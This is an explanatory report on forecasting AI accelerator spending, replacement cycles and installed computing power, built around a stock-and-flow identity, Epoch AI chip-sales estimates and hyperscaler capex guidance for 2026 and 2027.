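# Forecasting AI Hardware Spending, Replacement Cycles and Total Computing Power

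## What is being forecast and how the parts fit together

AI computing power is the rate at which the world's AI chips can carry out arithmetic. Companies need it to train AI models and to run them for customers, so the total limits how much of either they can do. That total depends on how much companies spend on chips, how much computing power each dollar buys, what suppliers can deliver and how long owners keep the chips running.

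### Accelerators, their buyers and capital expenditure

An accelerator is a chip built for AI calculations. Most of an AI model's work is multiplying large grids of numbers, and an accelerator does many thousands of the individual multiplications at once. The main kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, puts the 2025 price of an Nvidia H100 GPU at $26,000.

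Accelerators differ so much in computing power that the number of chips is a poor measure of the total, so forecasters convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, does this by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers) by the H100's rate. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The peak rates come from specification sheets, so two fleets with the same total can do different amounts of work in practice.

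Five companies own most of this hardware: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that these hyperscalers, the largest owners of cloud services and data centers, held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes separate estimates of the hardware AI developers use, which they may not own. Anthropic, for instance, rents TPUs from Google's cloud, so adding its rented chips to the ones Google owns would count the same hardware twice.

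Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets, which for hyperscalers are mainly servers, networks and data centers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. They planned to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) describes spending on that scale as nearly three times the level of two years before.

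Only part of this money buys accelerators. Amazon's figure also covers warehouses, trucks and satellites, as Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* points out. Companies also differ on whether to count finance leases, under which they take equipment now and pay for it over several years. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* rebuilt the totals from regulatory filings and found that the five companies spent nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. Yet Epoch AI's estimates of accelerator purchases that year sum to only about $196 billion worldwide. Much of the difference is spent on the rest of the server, the building and its power supply. One estimate in Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the price of a complete eight-GPU H100 server about 38% above that of its GPUs, before the cost of the building and power supply.

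### The stock-and-flow identity

The installed base is all the accelerators that companies have bought and not yet retired. Next year's installed computing power equals this year's, minus what owners retire, plus spending on accelerators multiplied by the computing power each dollar buys:

Kₜ₊₁ = Kₜ − Rₜ + Sₜ × Pₜ

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| t | The year | – |
| Kₜ | Installed computing power at the start of year t | H100-equivalents |
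| Rₜ | Computing power that owners retire during year t | H100-equivalents |
| Sₜ | Spending on accelerators during year t | Dollars, adjusted for inflation |
| Pₜ | Price-performance: peak computing power per dollar of purchase price | H100-equivalents per inflation-adjusted dollar |

Suppose a company starts the year with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and retires 50,000. It spends $10 billion on accelerators at $20,000 per H100-equivalent, which buys 500,000. It ends the year with 1,450,000.

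The equation is true by definition, so any error in a forecast comes from the estimates of its terms. Sₜ is the hardest to estimate because companies publish capex but seldom say how much of it they spent on chips. The forecaster has to multiply capex by an estimated accelerator share.

The delay between a chip's sale and its first use also affects how much computing power is installed. Epoch AI built an early version of this account for Nvidia's chips alone, adding up purchases, deducting failed chips and assuming a delay of three months. Installed computing power grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year from 2019. If cumulative sales are growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, a three-month delay means that about a fifth of all the computing power ever sold is not yet in use.

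### The growth rule and a check on it

Call the computing power that companies buy in a year Fₜ, so that Fₜ = Sₜ × Pₜ. Dividing next year's purchases by this year's gives

Fₜ₊₁ ÷ Fₜ = (Sₜ₊₁ ÷ Sₜ) × (Pₜ₊₁ ÷ Pₜ)

The growth factor for computing power sold is the growth factor for spending times the growth factor for price-performance. If spending rises 70% and price-performance rises 49%, computing power sold rises 153% (1.70 × 1.49 ≈ 2.53), rather than the 119% found by adding the percentages.

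Those two percentages are Epoch AI estimates. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the hyperscalers' filings and found capex growing about 70% a year. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, reports price-performance growing by a factor of 1.49 a year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives 2.53, close to the factor of 2.5 a year that the dashboard reports for growth in the computing power of accelerators sold each quarter.

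This is a closer match than the inputs deserve.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Coverage | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | 1.7× | Five companies; cash spending, buildings included | Q2 2023 to Q1 2026 |
| Price-performance | 1.49× | 24 accelerators sold worldwide; chip price only | Q1 2023 to Q4 2025 |
| Computing power sold | 2.5× | Accelerators from the main designers, worldwide | Since 2024 |

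The rule requires spending on accelerators, and capex can substitute for it only while accelerators' share of capex holds steady. That share rose in 2023, as accelerator spending jumped from $3.8 billion in the first quarter to $15.5 billion in the fourth, growing much faster than capex as a whole. Computing power sold grew roughly sixfold that year. Capex growth of 1.7 times could not have produced that increase, because Epoch AI found price-performance almost flat until mid-2024. By 2025 accelerator spending and capex were growing at similar rates, with accelerator spending up 63% after inflation and capex at the four largest spenders up 66%.

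The choice of period also makes the match look better. The 2.5 figure excludes the surge of 2023, while the other two trends include it. Epoch AI had earlier estimated, from data starting in 2022, that computing power sold grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, and the rule would have matched that figure poorly.

Two smaller mismatches concern units. First, the 1.49 is adjusted for inflation, while capex is not. The unadjusted figure is 1.45, which lowers the product to 2.47. Second, the price-performance series measures each chip's computing power in its fastest number format, while H100-equivalents count only 8-bit operations. This makes little difference for most chips, but Nvidia's GB300, which costs about $43,000 and was the largest single item of spending in late 2025, equals about 3.8 H100s on the first measure and 2.5 on the second.

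The rule is not precise enough to justify a second decimal place, even with perfect data. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for price-performance growth runs from 1.36 to 1.66, and multiplying those bounds by 1.7 gives a range of 2.3 to 2.8.

Epoch AI's price-performance data allow a like-for-like calculation using spending on accelerators alone. That spending grew by a factor of 1.63, from about $120 billion in 2024 to $196 billion in 2025, and each dollar bought 91% more computing power. Multiplying 1.63 by 1.91 gives 3.1, which must equal the growth in computing power on this measure because the researchers calculated price-performance as computing power divided by spending. This is well above the trend of 2.5 because buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's successor to the H100 generation, in 2025. Such gains arrive with new chips, so the trend is a better guide for a five-year forecast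 than for next year. Epoch AI saw some signs of a further slowdown in sales growth by late 2026, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin.

The rule describes purchases. The installed base grows at the same rate only after purchases have grown steadily for some years. When growth in purchases slows, the installed base keeps growing faster than purchases for a while. This fits the 2.6-fold rise in total computing capacity over a year that Epoch AI reported in November 2026 and lists in *AI chips*.

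### Three lifetimes

Rₜ depends on how long accelerators last, and people use "lifetime" for three different things.

A chip's service life runs from its first use until its owner retires it. This is the lifetime that determines Rₜ. Epoch AI puts the typical service life at three to six years.

A chip's economic life is the period during which running it earns more than retiring or replacing it would. It can end when the chip's hourly income falls below its cash operating cost, which is the hourly cost of power, space and upkeep. The purchase price does not affect this comparison because the owner has already paid it. Economic life can also end while the chip still makes money, if a newer chip in its place would earn enough extra to repay its own cost.

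Accounting life is the number of years over which a company spreads a chip's cost in its accounts. The company pays cash at the start but deducts the cost from profit gradually, as depreciation. This is why, as Epoch AI notes, the hyperscalers can report rising profits while capex absorbs their cash. Changing the accounting life changes reported profit without affecting how the chips run.

Suppose a company buys an accelerator for $30,000 and depreciates it over six years, at $5,000 a year. After four years, a newer chip would earn more in its place, but the company has promised the old one to a customer until the end of year five and retires it then. The accounting life is six years, the economic life four and the service life five. A forecaster who used the six years from the annual report would count the chip in the installed base for a year after it was retired.

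### Expansion and replacement

Sₜ includes both purchases that expand the installed base and purchases that replace retired hardware, so the base's net growth is Sₜ × Pₜ − Rₜ.

How much replacement matters depends mostly on how fast purchases are growing. If they grow by a constant factor G each year, a fraction 1 ÷ Gᴸ of all computing power ever bought is more than L years old.

| Yearly growth in purchases (G) | Share over 3 years old | Share over 5 years old |
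|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 6% | 1% |
| 1.5× | 30% | 13% |
| 1.2× | 58% | 40% |

At recent growth rates, even a large error in assumed retirements has little effect on a forecast. Epoch AI tried average hardware lives of three, five and nine years in its Nvidia estimate and got growth of 2.3 times a year each time. It left retirements out of its later sales data and called the effect negligible, which was reasonable for the years covered. The lower rows of the table show why leaving them out would fail in a forecast where spending levels off.

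"Replacement" is itself ambiguous. An owner may want to restore the computing power it has lost, or to refill the electrical capacity that the old chips used. The two differ because of energy efficiency, the computing power a chip delivers per watt of electricity it draws. Take an owner retiring 30,000 A100s, the Nvidia generation before the H100. On the specifications in Epoch AI's sales data they draw 12 megawatts and supply about 9,500 H100-equivalents. Some 3,750 of Nvidia's newer B200s would restore that computing power for about $139 million, and would draw only 4.5 megawatts. Filling all 12 megawatts would take 10,000 B200s at $370 million and would supply about 25,300 H100-equivalents. (These are figures for the chips alone. A data center's total draw is roughly twice as high.)

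Rₜ is 9,500 in both cases. Replacing only the lost computing power leaves the total unchanged, while refilling the same megawatts adds nearly 16,000 H100-equivalents without any new power supply. A refresh removes old accelerators and installs new ones in the same power and space. Where electricity is scarcer than money, a refresh is a way to keep adding computing power, so a forecaster who assumes that all replacement spending only maintains the total will forecast too low.

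### The order of work

Each step below supplies something that a later one needs.

1. Estimate Kₜ, the computing power installed today.
2. Forecast capex from the companies' stated plans. Then test whether they can pay for it, starting with free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus cash capex.
3. Multiply capex by the accelerator share to get Sₜ, adding buyers outside the hyperscalers.
4. Project price-performance and energy efficiency from the chips that will actually be on sale.
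5. Compare the resulting purchases with the supply of chips, memory and electricity, and cut them back to whatever the scarcest of these allows.
6. Divide the installed base into cohorts, each made up of the accelerators bought in one period. Estimate their service lives and work out when replacement would pay, which gives Rₜ. Depreciation schedules help in judging future profits, but they do not give retirement dates.
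7. Run the identity one year at a time, carrying each year's result into the next, and compare the outcome with published projections and with how earlier ones fared.

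## Estimating how much AI computing power exists now

Chip designers rarely disclose how many accelerators they sell, so a forecaster has to estimate Kₜ, the installed computing power at the start of a projection, from indirect evidence. Epoch AI's sales database has such estimates for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and, more recently, Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer. The method varies by company because each discloses different information.

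### Nvidia: revenue divided by price

Every quarter Nvidia reports its "compute" revenue, which comes mostly from accelerators and leaves out most networking equipment. Epoch AI deducts 1–5% for software and cloud services and splits the rest among chip models, using what Nvidia's executives said on earnings calls. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price to estimate the number of chips.

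In Nvidia's fiscal year to January 2025, for example, compute revenue was $102.3 billion. If 97% of that was hardware, hardware revenue was $99.2 billion. About 13% of hardware revenue came from the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export rules for China. Blackwell chips brought in $11 billion in the final quarter. The rest came from two Hopper-generation chips, the H100 and the H200, which has more memory.

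| Chip | Revenue | Average price | Chips sold | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.3bn | $28,200 | 2.67m | 1.00 | 2.67m |
| H20 | $12.9bn | $12,200 | 1.06m | 0.15 | 0.16m |
| B200 (Blackwell) | $11.0bn | $37,000 | 0.30m | 2.53 | 0.75m |
| Total | $99.2bn | | 4.0m | | 3.58m |

Epoch AI's own figures for calendar 2024 are 2.67 million, 0.96 million and 0.20 million chips. The B200 figure is lower mainly because nearly a third of Nvidia's final fiscal quarter fell in January 2025.

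Price is the least reliable input. Epoch AI puts the average Hopper price in 2024 at between $25,000 and $32,000, and the estimated number of Hoppers falls from 3.0 million at the low price to 2.4 million at the high one. Prices in press reports vary even more widely, partly because some are for a bare chip and others are a share of the price of a complete server.

Epoch AI's model can be checked against a disclosure by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. (His slide gave 6 million Blackwells because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately.) The model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The two errors partly cancel, so the model's total is about 7% too low in H100-equivalents. The Hopper comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because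 the estimate was adjusted after the disclosure. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the researchers fixed a bug, found that their Hopper count now exceeded Nvidia's figure, and raised their assumed prices in response.

### The other designers

AMD reports a single data center revenue figure that combines its accelerators with ordinary server processors, so Epoch AI has to estimate the split from occasional remarks, such as AMD's statement that accelerator revenue passed $5 billion in 2024. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that accelerators made up 25% to 40% of the total, and the chip count is at least as uncertain.

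Google designs its TPUs but buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that arranges their manufacture. Broadcom's AI chip revenue in 2025 was about $20 billion. Its executives put custom accelerators at around 65% of that, or $13 billion, and Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion to Google. These chips had no open-market price in 2025, so Epoch AI adds up the costs of the processor, memory, packaging and assembly. It estimates that a TPUv7 costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make. If Broadcom's gross margin is 60%, a chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $5,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $12,500. Three outside estimates of the price were $8,000, $12,000 and $13,000.

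How much computing power Google got for its spending depends on which TPUs it bought. A TPUv7 has nearly twelve times the computing power of the older v5e for four to five times the price. In January 2026, Epoch AI concluded that Google's production switches between generations faster than it had assumed, and lowered its estimate of Broadcom's margin. The revision raised estimated spending by 3% and the number of chips by 5%, but computing power by 36%.

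Epoch AI estimated the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from known data centers. Satellite data and company statements suggested that two Amazon sites serving Anthropic held about 1.03 million of the chips at the end of 2025. The researchers assumed that these sites held 70–85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic used 60–90% of all Trainium2 chips. Dividing 1.03 million by the midpoints of both ranges gives 1.8 million. The full model gave 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. The first published figure was 2.5 million. In February 2026, Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million, and Epoch AI adopted that number. The change removed about 0.74 million H100-equivalents, or 4% of the worldwide total in the January data.

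The Huawei figures combine other analysts' counts, which disagree. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 of Huawei's newer 910C chips and 152,000 of the older 910B. Bernstein, an investment research firm, expected 350,000 of each, and the US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000. Epoch AI mostly followed SemiAnalysis, whose work is more detailed, and estimated 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Bernstein's counts would give about 390,000, so the interval doesn't cover the full range of the analysts' estimates.

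Epoch AI combines the uncertain inputs with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value from each input's range, calculates the result and repeats this many times. Epoch AI uses the median as its estimate and the middle 90% of results as its interval. For a single chip in a single quarter, the interval typically extends a factor of about 1.5 either side of the median. The intervals for Nvidia chips are narrower. For example, the estimate for Hopper chips in the third quarter of 2024 was 791,000, with an interval of 676,000 to 930,000.

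### The total and each designer's share

Epoch AI estimates that the chip designers it covers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its first total, in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, was "more than 15 million", based on data that ended partway through the fourth quarter.

The breakdown below adds up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates through September 2025, corrected for the Trainium2 revision. The fourth-quarter figures come from Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of shipments that uses the same measure.

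| Designer | Sold by end of 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | Share of total | Share of Q4 2025 sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 13.6 | 67% | 66% |
| Google | 3.8 | 19% | 22% |
| AMD | 1.2 | 6% | 5% |
| Amazon | 1.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Huawei | 0.7 | 3% | 3% |
| All five | 20.4 | | |

Errors for individual chips partly cancel in the total, but an error in Nvidia's prices affects two-thirds of it. Epoch AI also leaves out some designers, including Microsoft, Meta, Intel and the startup Cerebras, which it thinks probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Together with the 7% miss on Nvidia and the 4% Trainium revision, this suggests a margin of about 20% either way on the total. That margin is a judgment rather than a result of the simulations.

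### Whether growth has slowed

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated growth of 2.5 times a year since 2024 in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year doubles every 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g months, which is about seven months at the first rate and nine at the second. Over five years, the first rate would multiply annual sales by about 390 and the second by about 98.

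Epoch AI fitted its January trend to the computing power sold each quarter, although it described the result as growth in "total available computing capacity", which sounds like the installed base. The October estimate also measures quarterly sales. The main difference is that the January trend includes the surge of 2023.

The January data include AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024, so their addition looks like growth. Those three make up a quarter of the computing power sold in the first three months of that year. Epoch AI thought the effect on the trend was probably minimal, but counting only Nvidia and Google avoids the problem.

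| Fourth quarter of | Nvidia and Google sales (H100-equivalents) | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91,000 | – |
| 2023 | 534,000 | 5.9× |
| 2024 | 1,521,000 | 2.9× |
| 2025 | 3,936,000 | 2.6× |

The 2022 figure doesn't include Google's October purchases, so 5.9 is slightly too high. Growth slowed sharply after 2023. The later drop from 2.9 to 2.6 is too small to distinguish from errors in the estimates.

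Individual quarters in 2026 are an even less reliable guide. Venkat Somala and Josh You found in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that shipments doubled between the second and third quarters. That implies about 1 million H100-equivalents in the second quarter, barely more than the 976,000 that Google received in the last quarter of 2025. Growth would therefore have looked stalled in the first half of the year and very fast in the third quarter. Over all three quarters, shipments grew at a rate of 2.6 times a year.

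### How the total depends on the unit

There were roughly 20 million individual AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). This is close to the total in H100-equivalents only because millions of chips weaker than the H100 happen to offset the more powerful Blackwells. Nvidia accounts for about half of all chips but two-thirds of computing power. The choice of unit matters even more for Google, because its chip generations differ so widely.

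H100-equivalents have a weakness too, because they measure arithmetic performance but not memory. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, yet each counts as one H100-equivalent. Chinese buyers paid about $12,000 for an H20, over 40% of the price of a Hopper, for 15% of the arithmetic performance. They paid this premium partly because they had few alternatives, but it also suggests that they valued something besides arithmetic performance.

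Memory matters most for inference, which means running a trained model. To produce each word, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, along with a stored record of the text so far. The arithmetic units are often idle until this data arrives. AI agents add to the delay because their long tasks produce long records. Large models also run across many chips, which have to exchange results constantly.

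Jason Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which combines a chip's arithmetic, memory and communication with other chips into one rating. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to chip sales and found that capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times.

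If the mid-2025 stock counts as 1 unit of both arithmetic and agent capacity, new chips added 1.6 units of arithmetic and 3.6 units of agent capacity over the following year. An H100-equivalent sold in that year therefore provided, on average, 2.25 times as much agent capacity as one sold earlier. The 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity is a poor rate to project forward, because much of it came from the switch to newer chips, and Li expects growth to slow.

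The best unit depends on the question. H100-equivalents suit a projection that starts from spending, because they connect directly to chip prices and power ratings. The index is better for estimating how many agents the world could run. Another option is to measure capacity for one specific model, as Epoch AI did when it estimated the world's capacity to serve Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model.

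### From chips sold to computing power available

Epoch AI tries to count chips when they reach the buyer, but the chips may take months more to start running. Factory data are further ahead of use, since designers usually sell a finished chip weeks or months after manufacturers use up its main components, according to Epoch AI. It estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 and about 16 million were running.

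The researchers assumed that chips take one quarter to come online, so the gap of 4 million chips is roughly what the designers sold in the fourth quarter. If the delay were two quarters, only about 12 million would have been running.

Amazon's chips offer some independent evidence on the delay between delivery and operation. If the site estimates are right, the two Anthropic data centers alone had 1.03 million Trainium2 chips online, or 74% of the 1.4 million Amazon had received. On Epoch AI's delivery timeline, about 76% would be in operation with a one-quarter delay and 54% with a two-quarter delay, so the longer delay looks unlikely for Amazon. Other buyers may be slower, since Amazon was installing its own chips in its own buildings. Counting chips site by site would establish the delay directly, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* so far covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing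 power.

Some chips wait longer because their data center has no electricity. Epoch AI says that these chips sit in warehouses, but doesn't estimate how many there are. The chips sold by the end of 2025 would draw about 13 gigawatts at full load, or about 26 gigawatts with cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI puts the capacity of AI data centers at the time at "roughly tens of gigawatts", which is too imprecise to show whether there was a large backlog or none. A forecaster can treat the backlog as a scenario and subtract about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from the end-2025 figure for each extra month of average delay.

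The database doesn't subtract retired chips, but this matters much less. The chips Nvidia and Google sold in 2022 make up only 1.4% of the end-2025 total. Even if owners had scrapped every chip those two companies sold before 2024, the total would fall by less than 8%.

Utilization, the share of peak computing power that chips deliver in practice, does not reduce Kₜ, because Kₜ measures capacity. A forecaster who discounted the installed base for utilization but counted new purchases at their peak rate would be mixing two units. Utilization matters when converting capacity into work done. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on H100s in 2024, the chips achieved about 38–43% of their peak arithmetic rate. That figure comes from one carefully tuned job, so it is weak evidence of how much of the world's hardware sits idle.

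These figures need to be brought forward a year. Designers had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025, and a 2.6-fold rise puts the total at about 32 million by mid-2026. Sales in the first half of 2026 therefore averaged 5 to 6 million a quarter. Assuming sales of 6 to 9 million in the third quarter, the total reaches 38 to 41 million by the end of September. With a one-quarter delay between sale and operation, those are the chips in operation at the end of December, so about 40 million H100-equivalents is a reasonable estimate of Kₜ for the start of 2027. Applying the 20% allowance gives a range of 32 to 48 million.

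## Forecasting next year's capital spending from company plans

The term to estimate after Kₜ is spending, Sₜ. For one or two years ahead, companies' plans are a better guide than a fitted trend, because companies order chips and start buildings well before they pay for them. A forecaster collects each company's guidance (the spending plan it gives investors), puts the figures on one accounting basis and compares them with signed contracts and outside forecasts. The forecaster then corrects the total for past errors and converts it from capex to accelerator spending, which chip suppliers' sales can help check.

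### What the companies plan

Fitzgerald keeps a running count of capex at the four largest spenders.

| Company | Capex, Q3 2026 | Growth on a year earlier | Plan for 2026, early in the year | Plan for 2026, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | 118% | $200bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | 114% | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | 30% | $140bn or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170bn |
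| Meta | $34.9bn | 80% | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | $210bn | 84% | $640bn or more | $720–740bn |

The first check is whether each company can reach its target in the last quarter of the year. The four had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves $205–225 billion, about as much as they spent in the third quarter. Spending by individual companies looks much less steady. Alphabet has to spend $63–73 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*), which is 23–42% more than in the third quarter, and Meta has to raise its spending by at least 41%.

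Amazon's target of $220 billion for 2026 implies that its spending growth will slow in the fourth quarter. Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and a free cash outflow of $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September, so its net purchases of property and equipment were $210.7 billion. It would hit the target by spending only about $9 billion more in the fourth quarter than a year earlier, whereas the third-quarter increase was over $40 billion. Amazon may well overshoot while Meta and Alphabet fall short, so the four-company total is safer to use than the individual companies' figures.

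Company guidance for 2027 is still mostly in words rather than figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and projects that revenue at AWS, its cloud business, will grow over 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Alphabet expects capex to "increase significantly". Microsoft said in July that capex would grow in its fiscal year to June 2027, which covers only the first half of calendar 2027. Fitzgerald also lists "accelerate" among the phrases from the October round of results. Such wording gives little indication of how large an increase will be. In October 2025 Alphabet predicted a "significant increase" for 2026, and its spending then more than doubled.

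### Putting the figures on one basis

Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so the forecaster has to add up quarterly spending to get calendar-year totals. Microsoft's quarters match calendar quarters, but Oracle's end in February, May, August and November, so four of them make a year that ends a month early. If spending is growing 70% a year, this one-month shift lowers Oracle's total by about 4%.

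Companies also differ in whether they count finance leases. Amazon's $220 billion counts only cash. Its cash capex in the third quarter was $75.9 billion, according to 陆 (2026), in *盘后股价下跌超7%，亚马逊高额资本支出“吓坏”华尔街*, while Fitzgerald's $78.7 billion includes finance leases. Microsoft's guidance also includes finance leases. Of the $41 billion it reported for the second quarter of 2026, $5.6 billion was new finance leases, mostly for large data center sites. Microsoft records a finance lease at its full value in the quarter it starts, so a single large site can make spending appear to jump. Either basis works if the forecaster uses it for every company and every year.

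Companies also change their definitions, which can make their guidance misleading. In April, Microsoft planned to spend about $190 billion in calendar year 2026. In July, Microsoft (2026) lowered the figure to $175 billion without changing its plans, because it had extended the assumed life of its data centers from 15 years to 25. Under US accounting rules, a lease that covers most of a building's life is a finance lease, which counts as capex. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so the longer assumed life makes it an operating lease, which does not count as capex.

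The later cut to $170 billion was a real reduction in planned spending. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, reports that Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, attributed the weak third quarter to delays in capacity that outside companies were due to deliver. On the April definition, Microsoft's plan therefore fell from $190 billion to about $185 billion. A forecaster who took the published figures at face value would see a cut of $20 billion instead of about $5 billion.

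Amazon's capex needs a further adjustment because it includes spending on businesses other than AWS. By Fitzgerald's figures, it rose by about $24 billion between the second and third quarters, but AWS accounted for only about $8 billion of that. The other $16 billion was over 40% of the quarterly increase for all four companies. AWS accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65%, of Amazon's $78.7 billion in capex, and a projection of AI hardware spending should start from the AWS figure.

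### Contracts already signed

Alphabet's contracts are much larger than its annual capex. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, along with $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that have not started. Alphabet has also promised $98.5 billion in backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment. It pays these only if the other companies fail to pay, so they do not belong in a capex forecast.

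Most of the purchase commitments fall due after 2027. At the end of June they totaled $811 billion, of which only about $200.7 billion was due within a year, according to 金融界's *Alphabet(GOOGL.US)AI军备竞赛“押注”加速* (2026). If the same share of the September total is due within a year, Alphabet will have to pay about $229 billion by September 2027. That is more than its entire 2026 capex plan, but the commitments also cover electricity, video rights and inventory.

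Forecasters should therefore use commitments to check guidance, not add them to it. When Alphabet pays for a server it had promised to buy, the payment counts as capex, so adding commitments to guidance would count the server twice. The $229 billion in commitments supports Alphabet's statement that spending will rise in 2027, but doesn't show by how much. It also makes a sudden cut less likely.

Leases that have not started need to be sorted by type, because a finance lease enters capex in full on the day it starts, while an operating lease never does. Much of the construction spending can also fall outside capex. Meta, for example, owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, so its share is about $8 billion. It will lease the Texas site from 2028 and the Louisiana site from 2029. The other $33 billion may never appear in a hyperscaler's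 capex, but the computing capacity will still exist.

### Outside forecasts for 2027

Published forecasts for 2027 range from about $1 trillion to more than $1.5 trillion. The highest is from the market research firm TrendForce, reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. In August, the credit rating agency Standard and Poor's forecast more than $1.3 trillion of AI infrastructure investment, according to 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026). A July analysis by Reuters, described in The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026), gives an expected increase of $534 billion between 2025 and 2027. The companies it covers spent nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025, so their 2027 total would be about $1.0 trillion.

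| Forecaster | Date (2026) | Companies | Capex in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | July | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle | About $1.0tn |
| Standard and Poor's | August | The same five and SpaceX | Over $1.3tn |
| TrendForce | October | The same five and ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu | Over $1.5tn |
| Fitzgerald | October | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | About $1.0tn |

Much of the spread between forecasts comes from which companies they count. TrendForce expects the nine companies it covers to spend $957 billion in 2026 and 60% more in 2027. If the four largest spenders grow at that rate from $730 billion in 2026, they will spend $1.17 trillion in 2027. Using that figure for TrendForce reduces its gap with Fitzgerald from about $530 billion to $170 billion, so the choice of companies explains about two-thirds of the gap.

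Standard and Poor's forecast appears to be closer to TrendForce's. If the four companies spent the $1.0 trillion that Fitzgerald forecasts, Oracle and SpaceX would have to spend $300 billion together to reach Standard and Poor's total. That seems high, since the five companies that TrendForce adds to the four account for only about $227 billion in 2026. If the four spent $1.17 trillion, Oracle and SpaceX would need to spend about $130 billion.

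The forecasts must differ in their definitions as well as their coverage. In September Morgan Stanley forecast $1.2 trillion of cloud capex worldwide, which is less than Standard and Poor's expected from six companies. TrendForce puts growth in 2026 at 106%, which implies that its nine companies spent about $465 billion in 2025. Epoch AI found roughly that much at five companies alone, so TrendForce probably left out some spending that Epoch AI counted. TrendForce's growth rate is therefore more useful than its total. The date of a forecast also matters, because forecasters have kept raising their figures. TrendForce, for example, had earlier expected growth of 50% in 2027.

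### How wrong these forecasts have been

In September 2025, analysts expected capital spending to grow by roughly 16 to 26% in 2026. The four companies spent about $415 billion in 2025, so the $730 billion midpoint of their October guidance implies growth of 76%. That midpoint is 40–52% above what the analysts' growth rates would give, even when applied to actual 2025 spending.

Forecasts improved sharply once companies published their plans. The table shows the October guidance divided by each earlier forecast. The final figures for 2026 will not be out until early 2027.

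| Forecast for 2026 | Forecast | October guidance | Guidance ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts, September 2025 | 16–26% growth | 76% growth | 1.40–1.52 |
| Analysts' consensus, January 2026 | $485bn | $730bn | 1.51 |
| Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, early 2026 | $505bn | $560bn | 1.11 |
| All four companies, July 2026 | $720–745bn | $720–740bn | 1.00 |

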